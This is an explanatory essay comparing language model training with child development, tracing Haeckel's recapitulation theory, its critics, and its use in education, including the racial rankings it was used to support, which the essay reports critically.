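# How far analogies between child development and model training hold

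## What does it mean to say that a model develops like a child?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them. A network can do nothing useful at first and improves as it processes data, so researchers often describe training in terms borrowed from childhood. They say that a network has critical periods, benefits from lessons ordered by difficulty, and babbles before it masters grammar. Most such comparisons now concern large language models, the text-producing networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

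In computing, the idea goes back to Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing estimated that sixty programmers might need fifty years to write a program that could pass for an adult in conversation. As a quicker alternative, he proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He supposed that a child's brain resembles a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and that educating the "child machine" would take about as much work as educating a human child. He compared the search for a good child machine to evolution. An experimenter would build one machine after another and keep the ones that learned well, so the structure of each machine corresponded to heredity and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection.

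*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025), a survey of research on how a model's abilities form during training, makes a much stronger version of the comparison. In the growing human brain, responses to fast speech sounds appear early and responses to whole words appear later. Kendiukhov writes that this trajectory "appears to be spontaneously recapitulated by LLMs during their training". The source for this sentence is *Emergence of Language in the Developing Brain* (Evanson, Bulteau and colleagues, 2025), which compared language models with recordings from inside the brains of 46 people. Evanson, Bulteau and colleagues used a different verb, writing that language models "spontaneously captured" the trajectory.

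Saying that a model "captures" a developmental trajectory means that its internal states statistically match brains of different ages. Saying that it "recapitulates" the trajectory makes the stronger claim that it goes through the same history again, which raises the question of why. Kendiukhov suggests that the layered structure of language may force any learning system, biological or artificial, down a similar path. Nineteenth-century biologists used "recapitulation" for the doctrine that an individual's development repeats, in compressed form, the adult forms of its ancestors. Later biologists abandoned that doctrine.

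### How training works

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its artificial neurons. The weights start out random (*To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Quanta Magazine), so the earliest predictions are no better than guesses. The training program measures the error in each prediction as a loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred.

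The program then works out the gradient, which shows for each weight how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and it moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. With $\theta_k$ for all the weights after $k$ steps, $J$ for the average loss and $\eta$ for the learning rate, the simplest form of the rule is

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta \nabla J(\theta_k)$$

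The learning rate sets the size of the change at each step. Developers use more elaborate variants, but a model acquires everything it learns in training through a long series of such steps.

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, shows how long a series of training steps can be. The institute published the data, the code and the models' intermediate states. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the smaller model has about seven billion weights and trained for one epoch, or complete pass, on 5.93 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, computer code and other text. Training on small datasets often takes many epochs. Each step used about four million tokens, so the pass took a little under one and a half million steps. The learning rate rose for the first 2,000 steps, a phase that engineers call warm-up, and then declined along a smooth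 curve towards a tenth of its peak.

During training, the engineers saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, which make a detailed comparison with children possible. A researcher can give the same test to fifty checkpoints of one model, much as a psychologist tests children of different ages. The researcher can also resume training from an early checkpoint on different data, which no psychologist can do with a child.

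Pretraining is the long first phase, in which the model learns to predict a large body of text. Its last part is called midtraining. *ReMiT* (2026) describes how developers lower the learning rate during midtraining, often nearly to zero, and shift from general web text towards selected material such as code, science and worked reasoning. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), they commonly introduce their best data while the rate is falling fast. For Olmo 3, midtraining used 100 billion tokens, under two per cent of the pretraining total, and a still shorter phase on long documents followed.

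Fine-tuning comes afterwards and is further training on narrower data. The version of Olmo 3 that writes out its reasoning learned first from examples of such reasoning, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally from rewards for good answers. All of the training for the larger model, which has 32 billion weights, took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors. About 47 of those days came before fine-tuning.

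### Maturation and learning

A child changes through learning, which depends on what the child happens to experience, and through maturation, which follows a biological timetable. Lancaster University's glossary entry *Maturation* defines the current sense of the term as the development of a function without any specific influence from the environment, so long as general conditions such as nutrition and oxygen stay within a normal range. According to the entry, people have used the term inconsistently.

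The human brain grows fivefold between infancy and adulthood while the number of neurons stays virtually the same, according to *Physical biology of human brain development*. The growth comes from new connections and from myelin, the fatty sheath that speeds up signals along nerve fibres. The brain forms many connections in the first two years of life, then prunes them until the late teens. *Functional Brain Networks Develop from a “Local to Distributed” Organization* explains that each process, whether forming connections, pruning them or adding myelin, follows its own timetable.

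Experience also affects these processes, so maturation and learning are hard to separate in any actual child. In the 1930s and 1940s the psychologists Arnold Gesell and Myrtle McGraw were publicly associated with maturation and John B. Watson with learning, but none of them fully held the extreme view, and Lancaster University's *Maturation versus learning debate* (2019) dismisses the debate as sterile. The experiment described in *Stimulating the motor development of very premature infants* shows why. Researchers gave very premature babies early practice at crawling on a miniature skateboard. Nine months after their due dates, these babies crawled more maturely than both an untrained group and babies who had spent the sessions lying face down on a mattress. The researchers found no such effect on walking.

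A standard network has nothing that corresponds to maturation. Engineers fix its architecture, meaning the number of artificial neurons and the pattern of connections among them, before training begins, and the number of weights stays the same throughout. The learning rate schedule looks most like a timetable, but engineers write that too, and can change it partway through training. Ettinger and colleagues stretched the second half of the schedule for the smaller Olmo 3 model to cover a full epoch, and cut the larger model's schedule short at 5.5 trillion tokens. The nearest thing to growth in their account is an increase in the length of text the model can handle at once, from 8,192 tokens to about 65,000, and engineers chose when to make that change.

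If a network becomes harder to alter late in training, earlier learning may have settled its weights into a configuration that is difficult to leave, or someone may simply have lowered the learning rate. Neither explanation involves a biological clock, which matters for every comparison with a child's declining capacity to change.

Children and language models differ in their experience as well as in their makeup. Evanson and colleagues estimate that a child needs a few million words of language, roughly a millionth of what Olmo 3 was trained on, so Turing's guess about the labour of education was far too low for machines of this kind. Children also get their language from people who respond to them, whereas a language model gets most of its language from a fixed body of text. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) count this mismatch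 among the main obstacles to using such models as accounts of human development.

### Five claims in one phrase

People who say that a model develops like a child can mean at least five things.

- Early experience has lasting effects. Naomi Saphra, who studies training at Harvard University, told Quanta Magazine that little things early on can push a model "in ways that it can't recover from". Kendiukhov ties the point to childhood and writes of critical periods in training that mirror those of human language, though the only work cited for the passage is an article by Ruben from 1997 about language development in people.
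- Data in an easy-to-hard order make a model learn better. Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, explain the benefits of midtraining partly in this way, by appeal to "curriculum learning".
- Skills arrive in the same order as they do in children. The sentence about recapitulation is a claim of this type, since it has models moving from features of language found in young brains to features found only in adult ones.
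- Training passes through stages, periods with a characteristic way of performing and comparatively rapid changes between them. Kendiukhov credits Chang and Bergen with finding three of these in language models, "analogous to human language development": babbling, then syntax, then meaning.
- A finished model has the mind of a child of a certain age. Kendiukhov comes near this when citing an experiment by Milička and colleagues, who asked language models to play children of various ages and found that the language grew more complex with the age of the character.

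That last experiment doesn't fit well in an argument about development, because Milička and colleagues changed the instruction, not the model. A finished model playing a one-year-old has not returned to an earlier checkpoint, just as an actor playing a child has not become younger. The result therefore doesn't show what the model could do a tenth of the way through training.

The word "curriculum" also needs care because its meaning has broadened. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) point out in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* that it originally meant a gradual increase in the difficulty or diversity of the examples. It has since come to cover any deliberate ordering of data. Olmo 3 had a "data curriculum" in this looser sense, with general text first and more mathematics and code later, so its success would not show that easier examples should come first.

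Evidence for one of the five claims also does not carry over to the others. Saphra accepts that early events can leave permanent marks but rejects the easy start. She once considered training a network on tidy newspaper prose before moving it to the informal language of social media. She came to regard a simple task early in training as "poison" for a larger system, because the network settles on simple solutions and then memorises the exceptions. She prefers to compare training to evolution rather than childhood, and told Quanta Magazine that it can leave vestigial structures in a model, which formed early and no longer do anything useful. Turing had likened evolution to the succession of machines, whereas Saphra likens it to the training of a single machine. Competent people can evidently compare the same process to quite different things in biology, which is one reason to be wary of arguing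 from the resemblance alone. Shah and colleagues similarly point out that a model's learning curve may look like a child's without the two sharing any mechanism of change.

### What people decide by the comparison

Developers have to choose which data a model gets and when, and their beliefs about development shape both choices. Liu and colleagues trained small language models, with between 70 million and one billion weights, and varied when computer code entered the training data and how much of the data it made up. Models could benefit from a large share of code if it was introduced early, but code introduced late worked better in small amounts, and adding more did not make up for the delay. They interpret this as a "plasticity window", a period when the model can still adjust to new material. A developer who accepts this interpretation will introduce specialised data earlier. But the learning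 rate in these runs fell on a preset schedule, so the models' weights also changed in smaller steps when late data arrived, which may explain part of the apparent loss of plasticity. A developer who suspects this might change the schedule instead of the timing of the data.

Safety measures also depend on the comparison. Kendiukhov wants researchers to watch for precursors of dangerous abilities, such as deception, and intervene during training rather than test the finished model. This works only if the abilities form in a recognisable way, with warning signs that are consistent across models. Other researchers propose to "raise" models on good values from the beginning of pretraining, which works only if early lessons survive later training. A wrong guess is expensive to correct, because a developer can repeat fine-tuning in days but has to restart pretraining to change what a model learned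 first.

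## What did recapitulation theory claim, and why did biologists give it up?

The idea of recapitulation is older than Darwin's theory of evolution. In 1811 the German anatomist Johann Friedrich Meckel drew parallels between the embryos of "higher" animals and the adults of "lower" ones, but biologists struggled to explain them. Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) suggested an explanation. If living species share ancestors, an embryo's stages might be a product of that ancestry (Barnes, summarising Gould's history of the subject in *Ontogeny and Phylogeny (1977), by Stephen Jay Gould*). Ernst Haeckel, a zoologist at the University of Jena and Darwin's best-known supporter in Germany, stated this idea as a law.

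### Haeckel's biogenetic law

Haeckel published the idea of recapitulation in *General Morphology of Organisms* (1866), where he also introduced the words "ontogeny", for the development of one individual, and "phylogeny", for the evolutionary history of its lineage. *From Idea to Law* (Porges, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to a group of numbered theses, including thesis 40, that phylogeny conditions ontogeny. In thesis 41, Haeckel calls ontogeny "the brief and rapid recapitulation of phylogenesis", governed by inheritance and adaptation. He adds in thesis 42 that an individual quickly repeats the most important changes of form that its ancestors went through during their long evolution. At the time, Haeckel thought the study of organic form was still too young to have laws. He first used the term "biogenetic law" in 1872, in a book on sponges.

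The law combines a claim about a pattern with a claim about its cause. Garstang's 1922 critique, *The Theory of Recapitulation*, quotes Haeckel's statement of the cause: "Phylogenesis is the mechanical cause of Ontogenesis." On this view, the sequence of ancestors produces the sequence of embryonic stages, so a human embryo has fish-like features because fish were among its ancestors.

Garstang, like most readers, took the ancestral forms to be adults. But Haeckel's thesis 42 mentions only changes of form. In *Haeckel's ABC of evolution and development*, Richardson and Keuck (2002) find that Haeckel never made clear whether embryos repeat whole ancestral stages or only single features.

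Embryos would repeat adult forms only if two processes operated. The first is terminal addition, in which evolution adds new features at the end of development. Suppose an ancestor develops through stages A and B and becomes an adult at C. If a descendant adds D, C becomes a stage it passes through before adulthood. Repeated over millions of generations, such additions would make development impossibly long, so the theory also requires a second process, condensation, in which earlier stages become shorter or disappear.

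Haeckel himself explained this with the alphabet. If the letters from A to Z stand for the ancestors of a species, its embryo might show only A, B, F, H, I, K and L. Sometimes a Greek letter would replace a Latin one, meaning that a stage had changed its form.

A biologist who accepted the law could use embryos to reconstruct ancestors that had left no fossils. Because many animals pass through a stage called the gastrula, a small sac with two layers of cells, Haeckel concluded that all animals descend from an ancestor whose adult form had that shape. He named it Gastraea.

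### Von Baer's laws and the gill arches

Karl Ernst von Baer, an embryologist from the Baltic provinces of Russia, had rejected Meckel's version of recapitulation in 1828. He proposed four laws:

- The general features of a large group of animals appear in an embryo before the special features of its own kind.
- Less general features develop out of more general ones, until the most specialised appear.
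- Embryos of different species grow less alike as they develop.
- An embryo of a higher animal never resembles the adult of a lower animal, only its embryo.

Von Baer's best-known illustration involved two small embryos that he had stored in alcohol and forgotten to label. He could no longer tell whether they were lizards, small birds or mammals (quoted in Levit, Hoßfeld and colleagues, *The biogenetic law and the Gastraea theory*, 2021). He also made fun of recapitulation by imagining an embryology textbook written by birds, who note that humans have no true feathers and conclude that even a nestling is more advanced (*Ernst Haeckel and the Biogenetic Law*, Oxford University Press).

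The gill arches of vertebrate embryos show how hard it can be to choose between the two accounts. Early in development, every vertebrate embryo has a row of arches on each side of the throat, with clefts between them. The arches develop into gills in fish and into parts of the jaw and ear in humans. A follower of Haeckel could say that the human embryo is repeating the gills of an adult fish, which condensation has pushed back to an early stage. A follower of von Baer could say that fish and humans start with the same arches and then build different things from them. Both accounts predict that human embryos will have arches, so finding them doesn't favour either.

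An adult fish breathes through lamellae, thin plates on its gill arches. Haeckel wrote that the embryos of reptiles, birds and mammals never have even a trace of them. Richardson and Keuck cite this passage to defend him against the charge that he believed human embryos have working gills, and the defence is fair. But the absence of lamellae also means that the arches of a human embryo resemble those of a fish embryo more closely than the gills of an adult fish, as von Baer's fourth law predicts.

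Garstang made a similar argument about tadpoles, which recapitulationists regarded as the fish stage of a frog's life. A tadpole has no scales, fin rays, paired fins or biting jaws, all of which the frog's adult fish ancestor must have had. Garstang concluded that the tadpole is a modified fish larva and pointed to the similar larvae of living lungfish.

### How Haeckel dealt with exceptions

Haeckel knew that embryos often fail to match the ancestral sequence. His theses 43 and 44 had already attributed this to shortcuts in development and to embryos adapting to their own conditions of life. In 1875 he called true recapitulation "palingenesis" and the later alterations that obscured it "caenogenesis". He classed the gill arches as palingenetic, and the yolk sac and the membranes around the embryo as caenogenetic. He also counted changes in the order of development as caenogenetic, such as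 the early appearance of the heart and brain in human embryos.

These allowances made the law very hard to test, because few observations can contradict it if stages can be missing, altered or out of order. Some critics have objected that birds descend from reptiles but bird embryos do not grow scales before feathers. That counts against a strict version of the law, but Haeckel could reply that a new stage had replaced the ancestral one. The anatomist Wilhelm His complained in 1874 that a fundamental law should have no exceptions.

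Haeckel had a partial answer, because he also used fossils and the anatomy of living adults to reconstruct ancestry, and these could help him decide which embryonic features were ancient. But where he needed them to interpret the embryo, the embryo was no longer independent evidence of ancestry. His descriptions of the law also varied. Richardson and Keuck found that on a single page of one book he claimed both that the parallel is always complete and that it is usually very incomplete.

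### Why biologists abandoned the law

Wilhelm His wanted embryologists to explain how an embryo develops instead of drawing family trees. He looked for physical causes within the embryo, such as uneven growth that makes a sheet of tissue bend and fold. If such growth forms an organ, knowing that an ancestor had the organ doesn't explain how the embryo makes it. *Ernst Haeckel's Biogenetic Law (1866)*, an encyclopedia article from Arizona State University, adds that he accused Haeckel of exaggerating how alike embryos are. To test the likeness, he traced pictures of embryos on paper, cut out the organs and weighed the pieces. The organs' proportions differed from species to species even in embryos.

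In the early twentieth century, experimental embryologists found that mismatches between embryos and supposed ancestors were more common than cases of recapitulation. Later discoveries about development also make it hard to see how condensation could work. An organ starts out small and simple, with unspecialised cells, whereas the adult organ is large and complex, with specialised ones. Richardson and Keuck argue that a change of timing alone could hardly turn one into the other. They add that even a new feature at the end of development requires earlier changes in gene and cell activity.

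Garstang attacked the causal claim. He argued that every adult grows from a fertilised egg, so a new kind of adult requires a change in the egg and in the development that follows. Similarly, a house differs from a cottage from the foundations up, and can't be made by just adding a storey. He concluded that Haeckel had cause and effect the wrong way round, and wrote that "Ontogeny does not recapitulate Phylogeny: it creates it."

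Garstang drew on genetics to support this. In some moth species that emerge in winter, the females have small wings or none, while the males have normal ones. Under terminal addition, the winged adult female should have become an earlier stage in the wingless female's life. Garstang saw no sign of that, only one adult form replacing another. The geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan had bred fruit flies with similar mutations, which showed how such a replacement could begin.

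Development can also slow down relative to sexual maturity. Certain Mexican salamanders can reproduce while they still have the form of a larva, so their adults have features that were juvenile in their ancestors. Garstang called this paedomorphosis. It is the opposite of recapitulation, in which features of ancestral adults appear in the young of their descendants.

Gould, a Harvard palaeontologist, asked in *Ontogeny and Phylogeny* (1977) which of these developments brought the theory down. According to a description of the book by CARTA, a Californian centre for research on human origins, he concluded that it was the rise of genetics and not "the weight of contrary data". Barnes lists more causes, including evidence that development can slow down, but also reports Gould's view that new causal explanations made the law irrelevant. The timing supports Gould. Von Baer's objections were older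 than the law, and Wilhelm His published his own only eight years after it appeared, yet the law remained popular for decades and spread into psychology and schools. Biologists could explain away the awkward cases while they had no better theory of inheritance. Genetics gave them one, and it offered no reason to expect evolutionary change mainly at the end of development, because a mutation can affect any stage.

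Contrary evidence still mattered, because Garstang needed his moths and tadpoles to show what the new theory explained. Levit and Hossfeld (2026) describe how Victor Franz in Germany and Alexei Sewertzoff in Russia revised the law between the world wars instead of dropping it. Sewertzoff's version made recapitulation one of several possible results of evolution. Changes late in development can produce it, changes in the middle produce it only partly, and changes at the start don't produce it.

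### The dispute over Haeckel's drawings

Richardson and Keuck think that a dispute over Haeckel's pictures contributed a good deal to his downfall. In a popular book of 1868, he printed three pictures side by side, presented as embryos of a dog, a chicken and a turtle. The Swiss zoologist Ludwig Rütimeyer noticed that all three came from the same woodcut. Haeckel later admitted this, called it "an imprudent folly" and blamed a lack of time.

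Haeckel's most famous plate appeared in 1874 and shows eight species, from fish to human, at three stages of development. The embryos in the top row look almost identical. Critics accused him of inventing most of the figures. Richardson and Keuck searched older books for pictures he might have copied. They concluded that many of his later-stage embryos are accurate copies, but that he often altered the earliest ones to look more alike. In several cases he seems to have removed the limb buds, the small swellings that grow into arms and legs.

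Haeckel's defenders reply that he simplified his drawings for the general public. A 1981 study by Reinhard Gursch concluded that the drawings were reconstructions, a practice scientists of the time accepted, but that Haeckel should have told his readers. This defence works better for the omitted membranes, which Haeckel did mention in a later edition, than for the missing limb buds, because leaving those out makes the embryos look more alike.

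Some of the accusations were also unfair. Wilhelm His replied with drawings of his own, but most of them showed older embryos, in which Haeckel too had drawn differences between species. He gave one deer embryo cloven hooves at an age when, judging by other studies, the cleft has not yet formed. He also accused Haeckel of distorting a published picture of a human embryo, but Richardson and Keuck found a different picture in the same book that matches Haeckel's version better. The often-repeated story that a court or university convicted Haeckel of fraud appears to be false.

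Even accurate drawings would not have proved the biogenetic law, because the plate compares embryos with other embryos, and von Baer also expected those to look alike at first and then diverge. The evidence for evolution does not depend on the plate either. The embryologist Franz Keibel severely criticised Haeckel's illustrations in 1909 but still agreed that similarities between embryos are evidence of common descent.

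### What survives

Embryos of related species do share features, and some of these appear in the order in which they evolved. Richardson and Keuck list nineteen studies with possible evidence of this, on subjects ranging from the shells of giant clams to the hind limbs of whale and dolphin embryos. Nearly all of the studies concern single features, and Richardson and Keuck found no evidence that any vertebrate repeats a whole ancestral stage.

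Biologists have also revised von Baer's picture of embryos that start alike and steadily diverge. The earliest embryos of related species can differ considerably, for instance in egg size and in how the egg divides. Many biologists now favour an hourglass model, in which embryos differ at first, become most alike in a middle phase and then diverge again. In the 1990s Denis Duboule and Rudolf Raff argued that embryos are most alike in the middle phase because the body plan forms then, and so many processes depend on one another that almost any change would be fatal.

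Tomislav Domazet-Lošo and Diethard Tautz tested the model in 2010 by measuring gene activity in zebrafish at many points in the life cycle. They first estimated when each gene had evolved by checking which other groups of organisms have a related gene. Genes shared with bacteria, for example, are very old, while genes found only in zebrafish are young. They gave each gene $i$ an age rank $p_i$, with 1 for the oldest, and combined the ranks with the gene's activity $e_{is}$ at each stage $s$:

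$$\mathrm{TAI}_s = \frac{\sum_i p_i\, e_{is}}{\sum_i e_{is}}$$

The result, which they named the transcriptome age index, is the average age rank of the genes, weighted by activity. If a gene of rank 1 accounted for three quarters of the activity and a gene of rank 10 for the rest, the index would be 3.25. A lower number means the active genes are older on average. The index was lowest in the middle phase and higher before and after it, as the hourglass model predicts.

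The index measures the age of genes and not the shape of the body, so this result does not mean that the embryo looks like an ancestor in the middle phase. Domazet-Lošo and Tautz also found that ageing fish rely increasingly on old genes, and nobody would say that an ageing fish is returning to an ancestral form. A technical limitation is that the index weights genes by their activity, so a few extremely active ones can have a large effect on it.

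The hourglass remains in dispute. Levit and colleagues report that studies of mice, other vertebrates and even plants have found similar patterns, while other studies have found none. Its cause is also uncertain. If changes in the middle phase are so often fatal, more embryos should die then than at other times, but Uchida and colleagues found in 2018 that death rates were highest before that phase.

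## What happened when recapitulation was applied to children?

The idea that a child repeats the history of humanity entered education before Haeckel published his law. In 1861 the English philosopher Herbert Spencer argued in a book on schooling that if humanity had mastered the kinds of knowledge in a particular order, every child would be apt to learn them in the same order. He concluded that education should be "a repetition of civilisation in little".

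Spencer gave two reasons why children must learn in the order humanity did. The first was heredity. He believed that the effects of circumstances accumulate over generations, so that a French child grows into a French man even among strangers. An order of learning could be inherited the same way. The second reason did not depend on heredity. Humanity had reached its knowledge of each subject by one route, and Spencer inferred that the human mind could reach it by no other. Since a child faces the same world with the same kind of mind, he thought the child must take the same route.

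Some of the advice Spencer drew from this still sounds sensible. He wanted teachers to start with objects and leave abstractions for later, to teach grammar only after a child could use the language, and to let children discover as much as possible for themselves. But a teacher could arrive at all of that by watching children, without a theory of how civilisation developed.

Genetics undermined the argument from heredity, because what a parent learns does not change the genes the parent passes on. The argument that only one route is possible is harder to dismiss. Kendiukhov's suggestion that the layered structure of language may force any learner to follow a similar path has the same form.

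### Hall's child psychology

In the United States, the psychologist G. Stanley Hall, president of Clark University, based a science of childhood on recapitulation. His *Adolescence* (1904) places children aged nine to eleven at "a terminal stage in human development at some post-simian point" (quoted in Davidson, *The Recapitulation Theory and Human Infancy*, 1914). In Hall's account, adolescents then repeat a later ascent, which he placed long before recorded history.

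Hall drew practical conclusions from recapitulation. According to New World Encyclopedia's *G. Stanley Hall*, he thought that children under six or seven live through their senses much as animals do, that formal schooling should begin at about eight, and that pushing a child ahead of its stage does harm. He also believed that people could pass on improvements they had acquired, and that the environment had the most influence of this kind during adolescence, so in his view the future of the species depended on how adults treated teenagers. In *Youth*, Hall reports with some satisfaction that parents, reading circles and teacher-training colleges used the large volumes. He produced that shorter book to give them the teaching advice at a lower price.

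### The culture-epoch schools

By then, German educators who followed the philosopher Johann Friedrich Herbart had based a curriculum on the parallel. Their leaders were Tuiskon Ziller in Leipzig and Wilhelm Rein at Jena, Haeckel's university. They held that a child should study the epochs of its nation's culture in order, as its mind passed through the corresponding stages.

In *Outlines of Pedagogics* (1893), Rein justified the order mainly by psychology. He argued that a child takes in a new idea only if it connects with ideas the child already has. Pupils must eventually understand the society they live in, but modern society is too complicated to start with. Earlier periods were simpler, and Rein held that a nation develops from simple conditions to complex ones, as a child does. He concluded that pupils should study the nation's past in order, beginning with the earliest periods. He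 also appealed to authority, listing supporters from Augustine to Spencer, including Goethe and Kant.

The book's American translator, C. C. Van Liew, added an account of the eight-year course for German elementary schools and sketched equivalents for England and the United States. Pupils started at about age six.

| School year | Age | Germany | England (proposed) | United States (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
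| 1 | 6–7 | Fairy tales | Local tales and fables | Local tales and fables |
| 2 | 7–8 | *Robinson Crusoe* | *Robinson Crusoe* | *Robinson Crusoe* |
| 3 | 8–9 | Legends of Thuringia | King Arthur and Robin Hood | Native American legends, pioneer stories |
| 4 | 9–10 | Tales of the Nibelungen | Anglo-Saxons, Danes, conversion to Christianity | Pioneer stories, continued |
| 5 | 10–11 | Conversion to Christianity | The same, continued | Discovery, exploration, the colonies |
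| 6 | 11–12 | The medieval emperors | Kings from 1066 to the Wars of the Roses | The colonies, continued |
| 7 | 12–13 | The Reformation | Renaissance and Reformation, to 1763 | The Revolution |
| 8 | 13–14 | The making of the nation | Modern England | The Constitution |

From the third year, German pupils also took a religious course that began with the biblical patriarchs and ended with Luther's catechism. Other subjects were based on history. Children learned a country's geography when that country came up in the story, and could draw churches and castles in the order of their architectural styles.

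Teachers chose *Robinson Crusoe* because a man alone on an island has to reinvent civilisation. In Defoe's novel, however, Crusoe soon salvages tools and guns from the wreck, so some teachers changed the story. In their version he makes his own clothes, pots and weapons from raw materials before he finds the ship, so that the child sees the first step of human culture before the later ones.

Britons, Americans and Australians studied the method in Germany or from its German sources and took it home. Strickland (1967), in *The Child, the Community, and Clio*, explains that American reformers of the 1890s were receptive because pupils were bored, the curriculum seemed irrelevant to an industrial country, and new subjects were crowding into it. They hoped that following a single historical sequence would unify the curriculum. The National Herbart Society debated culture epochs at its first two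 annual meetings, in 1895 and 1896, and a version of the programme ran in Detroit. John Dewey built the history of human industries into the curriculum of his experimental school at the University of Chicago, which opened in 1896.

Dewey never fully accepted recapitulation. Davidson recalls that Dewey asked what use it was to know the historical order if nobody could infer directly from it the right way to treat a growing child.

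### What the critics found

Percy Davidson, who taught education at Stanford University, wrote his monograph because teachers had borrowed a principle from embryology without checking whether embryologists still believed it. He counted a trait as evidence of recapitulation only if it corresponded to a trait of a probable ancestor and the child resembled that ancestor more than it resembled its own parents. To support the full theory, the traits also had to appear in the ancestral order.

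Hardly any of the published examples met these conditions. In the most popular one, boys seemed to be passing through a "savage" stage because they like throwing, hunting, fighting and forming gangs. Davidson replied that the "savages" were living people of the same species as the boys, so they could not be an ancestral stage. He thought that boys at play practise the skills adults needed when human nature took shape, which prepares them for a kind of adult life that has since changed.

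He had similarly plain explanations for other cases:

- Children's love of myths, bright colours and simple music, and their dislike of steady work, also occur in adults who have had little schooling. Lack of training accounts for both.
- A child's fear of thunder needs no memory of primitive terrors. Sudden loud noises frighten people of all ages, and a child can learn to fear other things by association.
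- A newborn's grip may well be left over from a time when infants clung to their mothers' hair. But that makes a human baby resemble a baby ape, where recapitulation needs an adult one.

The psychologist Edward Thorndike had attacked the theory a year earlier in *The Original Nature of Man*. He proposed instead that natural selection determines when a tendency appears, just as it determines the tendency's other features, so children have each instinct at the age when it is useful. Davidson cites him for this "utility" theory and for evidence that collecting, supposedly a childhood mania with ancient roots, is common among adults. The timing of sexual interest supports the utility theory. Sexual interest is one of the oldest drives in the animal kingdom, so if children strictly repeated ancestral history, it would appear early. It instead develops in late childhood and adolescence, when the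 body is becoming able to reproduce.

Even a sound biological law of recapitulation would not cover the school programmes' progression from legend to constitutional government, which is a change of culture within one species. Davidson pointed out that the culture-epoch theory needed three separate things to be true: cultures had to develop in a fixed order, children had to acquire culture in a fixed order, and both orders had to arise from the same necessity. Anthropologists had already found that peoples made their inventions in different orders, and psychologists had not agreed on how children's minds develop or on how much of that development was learned.

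Nobody had shown that the order of the lessons mattered. Van Liew could point to long observation of schools where the course went well, but the German pupils who did well on it had also had good stories, connected lessons and material that grew gradually harder, any of which might explain the result. To isolate the order, someone would have had to teach similar children the same stories in a different sequence. The closest thing to such a test happened by accident in Chicago, where the staff of Dewey's school replaced Roman history with American history after 1898. Strickland notes that pupils were still most interested when the teachers told it through people's lives. This was one school with no control group, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that the form of the lesson mattered more than the epoch.

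Davidson still thought that the growth of intelligence might follow the evolutionary order to some degree, and he left this as a hypothesis worth testing. He added that the same sequence might appear whenever anyone, at any age, passes from ignorance to understanding. If so, the order would come from what is being learned rather than from childhood.

### Ranking races and sexes

Many writers who believed that white European children pass through a "savage" stage went on to claim that adults of other peoples had stopped there. The American palaeontologist Edward Drinker Cope extended the argument to women, whose minds he likened to those of men at an earlier stage of development. Hall described most "savages" as children, or as adolescents of adult size, and placed adolescents low on an evolutionary scale, along with criminals and the insane. In 1898 the British writer Benjamin Kidd used the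 comparison with children to defend colonial rule in the tropics, arguing that peoples in their childhood could not develop the land themselves.

The culture-epoch course taught children the same ranking without stating it. In Van Liew's American version, pupils studied Native Americans in the third school year, right after Robinson Crusoe, as a stage they would then outgrow.

People who rejected the biology could still rank peoples from lower to higher. *Was John Dewey Ethnocentric?*, a study of the philosopher's Chicago years, concludes that he considered non-white Americans biologically equal to whites but socially deficient, and treated non-Western societies as earlier steps towards the industrial West. Davidson, who followed the anthropologist Franz Boas in holding that all races have essentially the same inherited mind, continued to write of "lower living races". The problem has not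 entirely gone away. Barkved's *Views of history and history teaching in Waldorf education* discusses culture-epoch theory and Eurocentrism as difficulties in the curriculum of the Waldorf schools, which follow the teachings of Rudolf Steiner.

The racial ranking persisted even when the theory was reversed. In the 1920s the Dutch anatomist Louis Bolk argued that humans had evolved by paedomorphosis, keeping the juvenile features of their ancestors. By that standard childlike features are advanced, so the old ranking of races should have been reversed too. Bolk chose different features and again ranked white people highest.

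### What psychology gained

Even so, developmental psychology owes a good deal to recapitulation. Few scholars in the nineteenth century considered infants a serious subject. The theory made infants seem like a source of evidence about evolution, and it encouraged scientists to keep detailed diaries of their own babies, using methods of observation they had learned from biology. The diaries remained useful to people who did not accept the theory. Hall and James Mark Baldwin, two of the discipline's founders, worked within recapitulation theory.

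The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget applied recapitulation more loosely, looking for parallels between children's thinking and the history of science. Some of the children he interviewed in the 1920s said that a thrown ball keeps moving because the air it displaces comes round and pushes it from behind. Ancient Greek philosophers had considered the same explanation. Piaget thought the two sequences run parallel because people who try to understand motion face similar constraints and must grasp certain ideas before they can form others, not because the children had inherited Greek physics.

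This is Spencer's argument from a single route, but it drops heredity and allows more variation. It is a much better theory than Hall's because neither sequence has to produce the other. It still needs evidence that the constraint exists. A few matching answers are not enough, because the Greeks were trained adults arguing with other theories, while a seven-year-old is answering an unfamiliar question from a stranger.

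### Four errors

Recapitulation misled able people for half a century, and the mistakes they made are easy to repeat with any two things that develop.

- They matched by eye. The physician A. A. Mumford saw the movements of ancient swimming animals in the waving limbs of newborn babies. Milicent Shinn, who kept a famous record of her niece's infancy, objected that babies also grimace, roll their heads and move their eyes out of step, none of which looks like swimming. Mumford had picked the movements that fitted.
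- They took a sequence for a cause. Legends came before constitutions in German history, and German children enjoyed legends before they could follow constitutional law, but the first fact does not produce the second. Legends are simply easier.
- They excused misfits. Hall put awkward cases down to "distortion" of the ancestral record, much as Haeckel had. When critics asked whether schools should teach alchemy before chemistry, Van Liew answered that the historical order applied only to historical subjects. He also let American pupils go from the pioneers back to Columbus, which he called a step backward in time but forward for the child. With that much freedom, almost any syllabus would agree with the theory.
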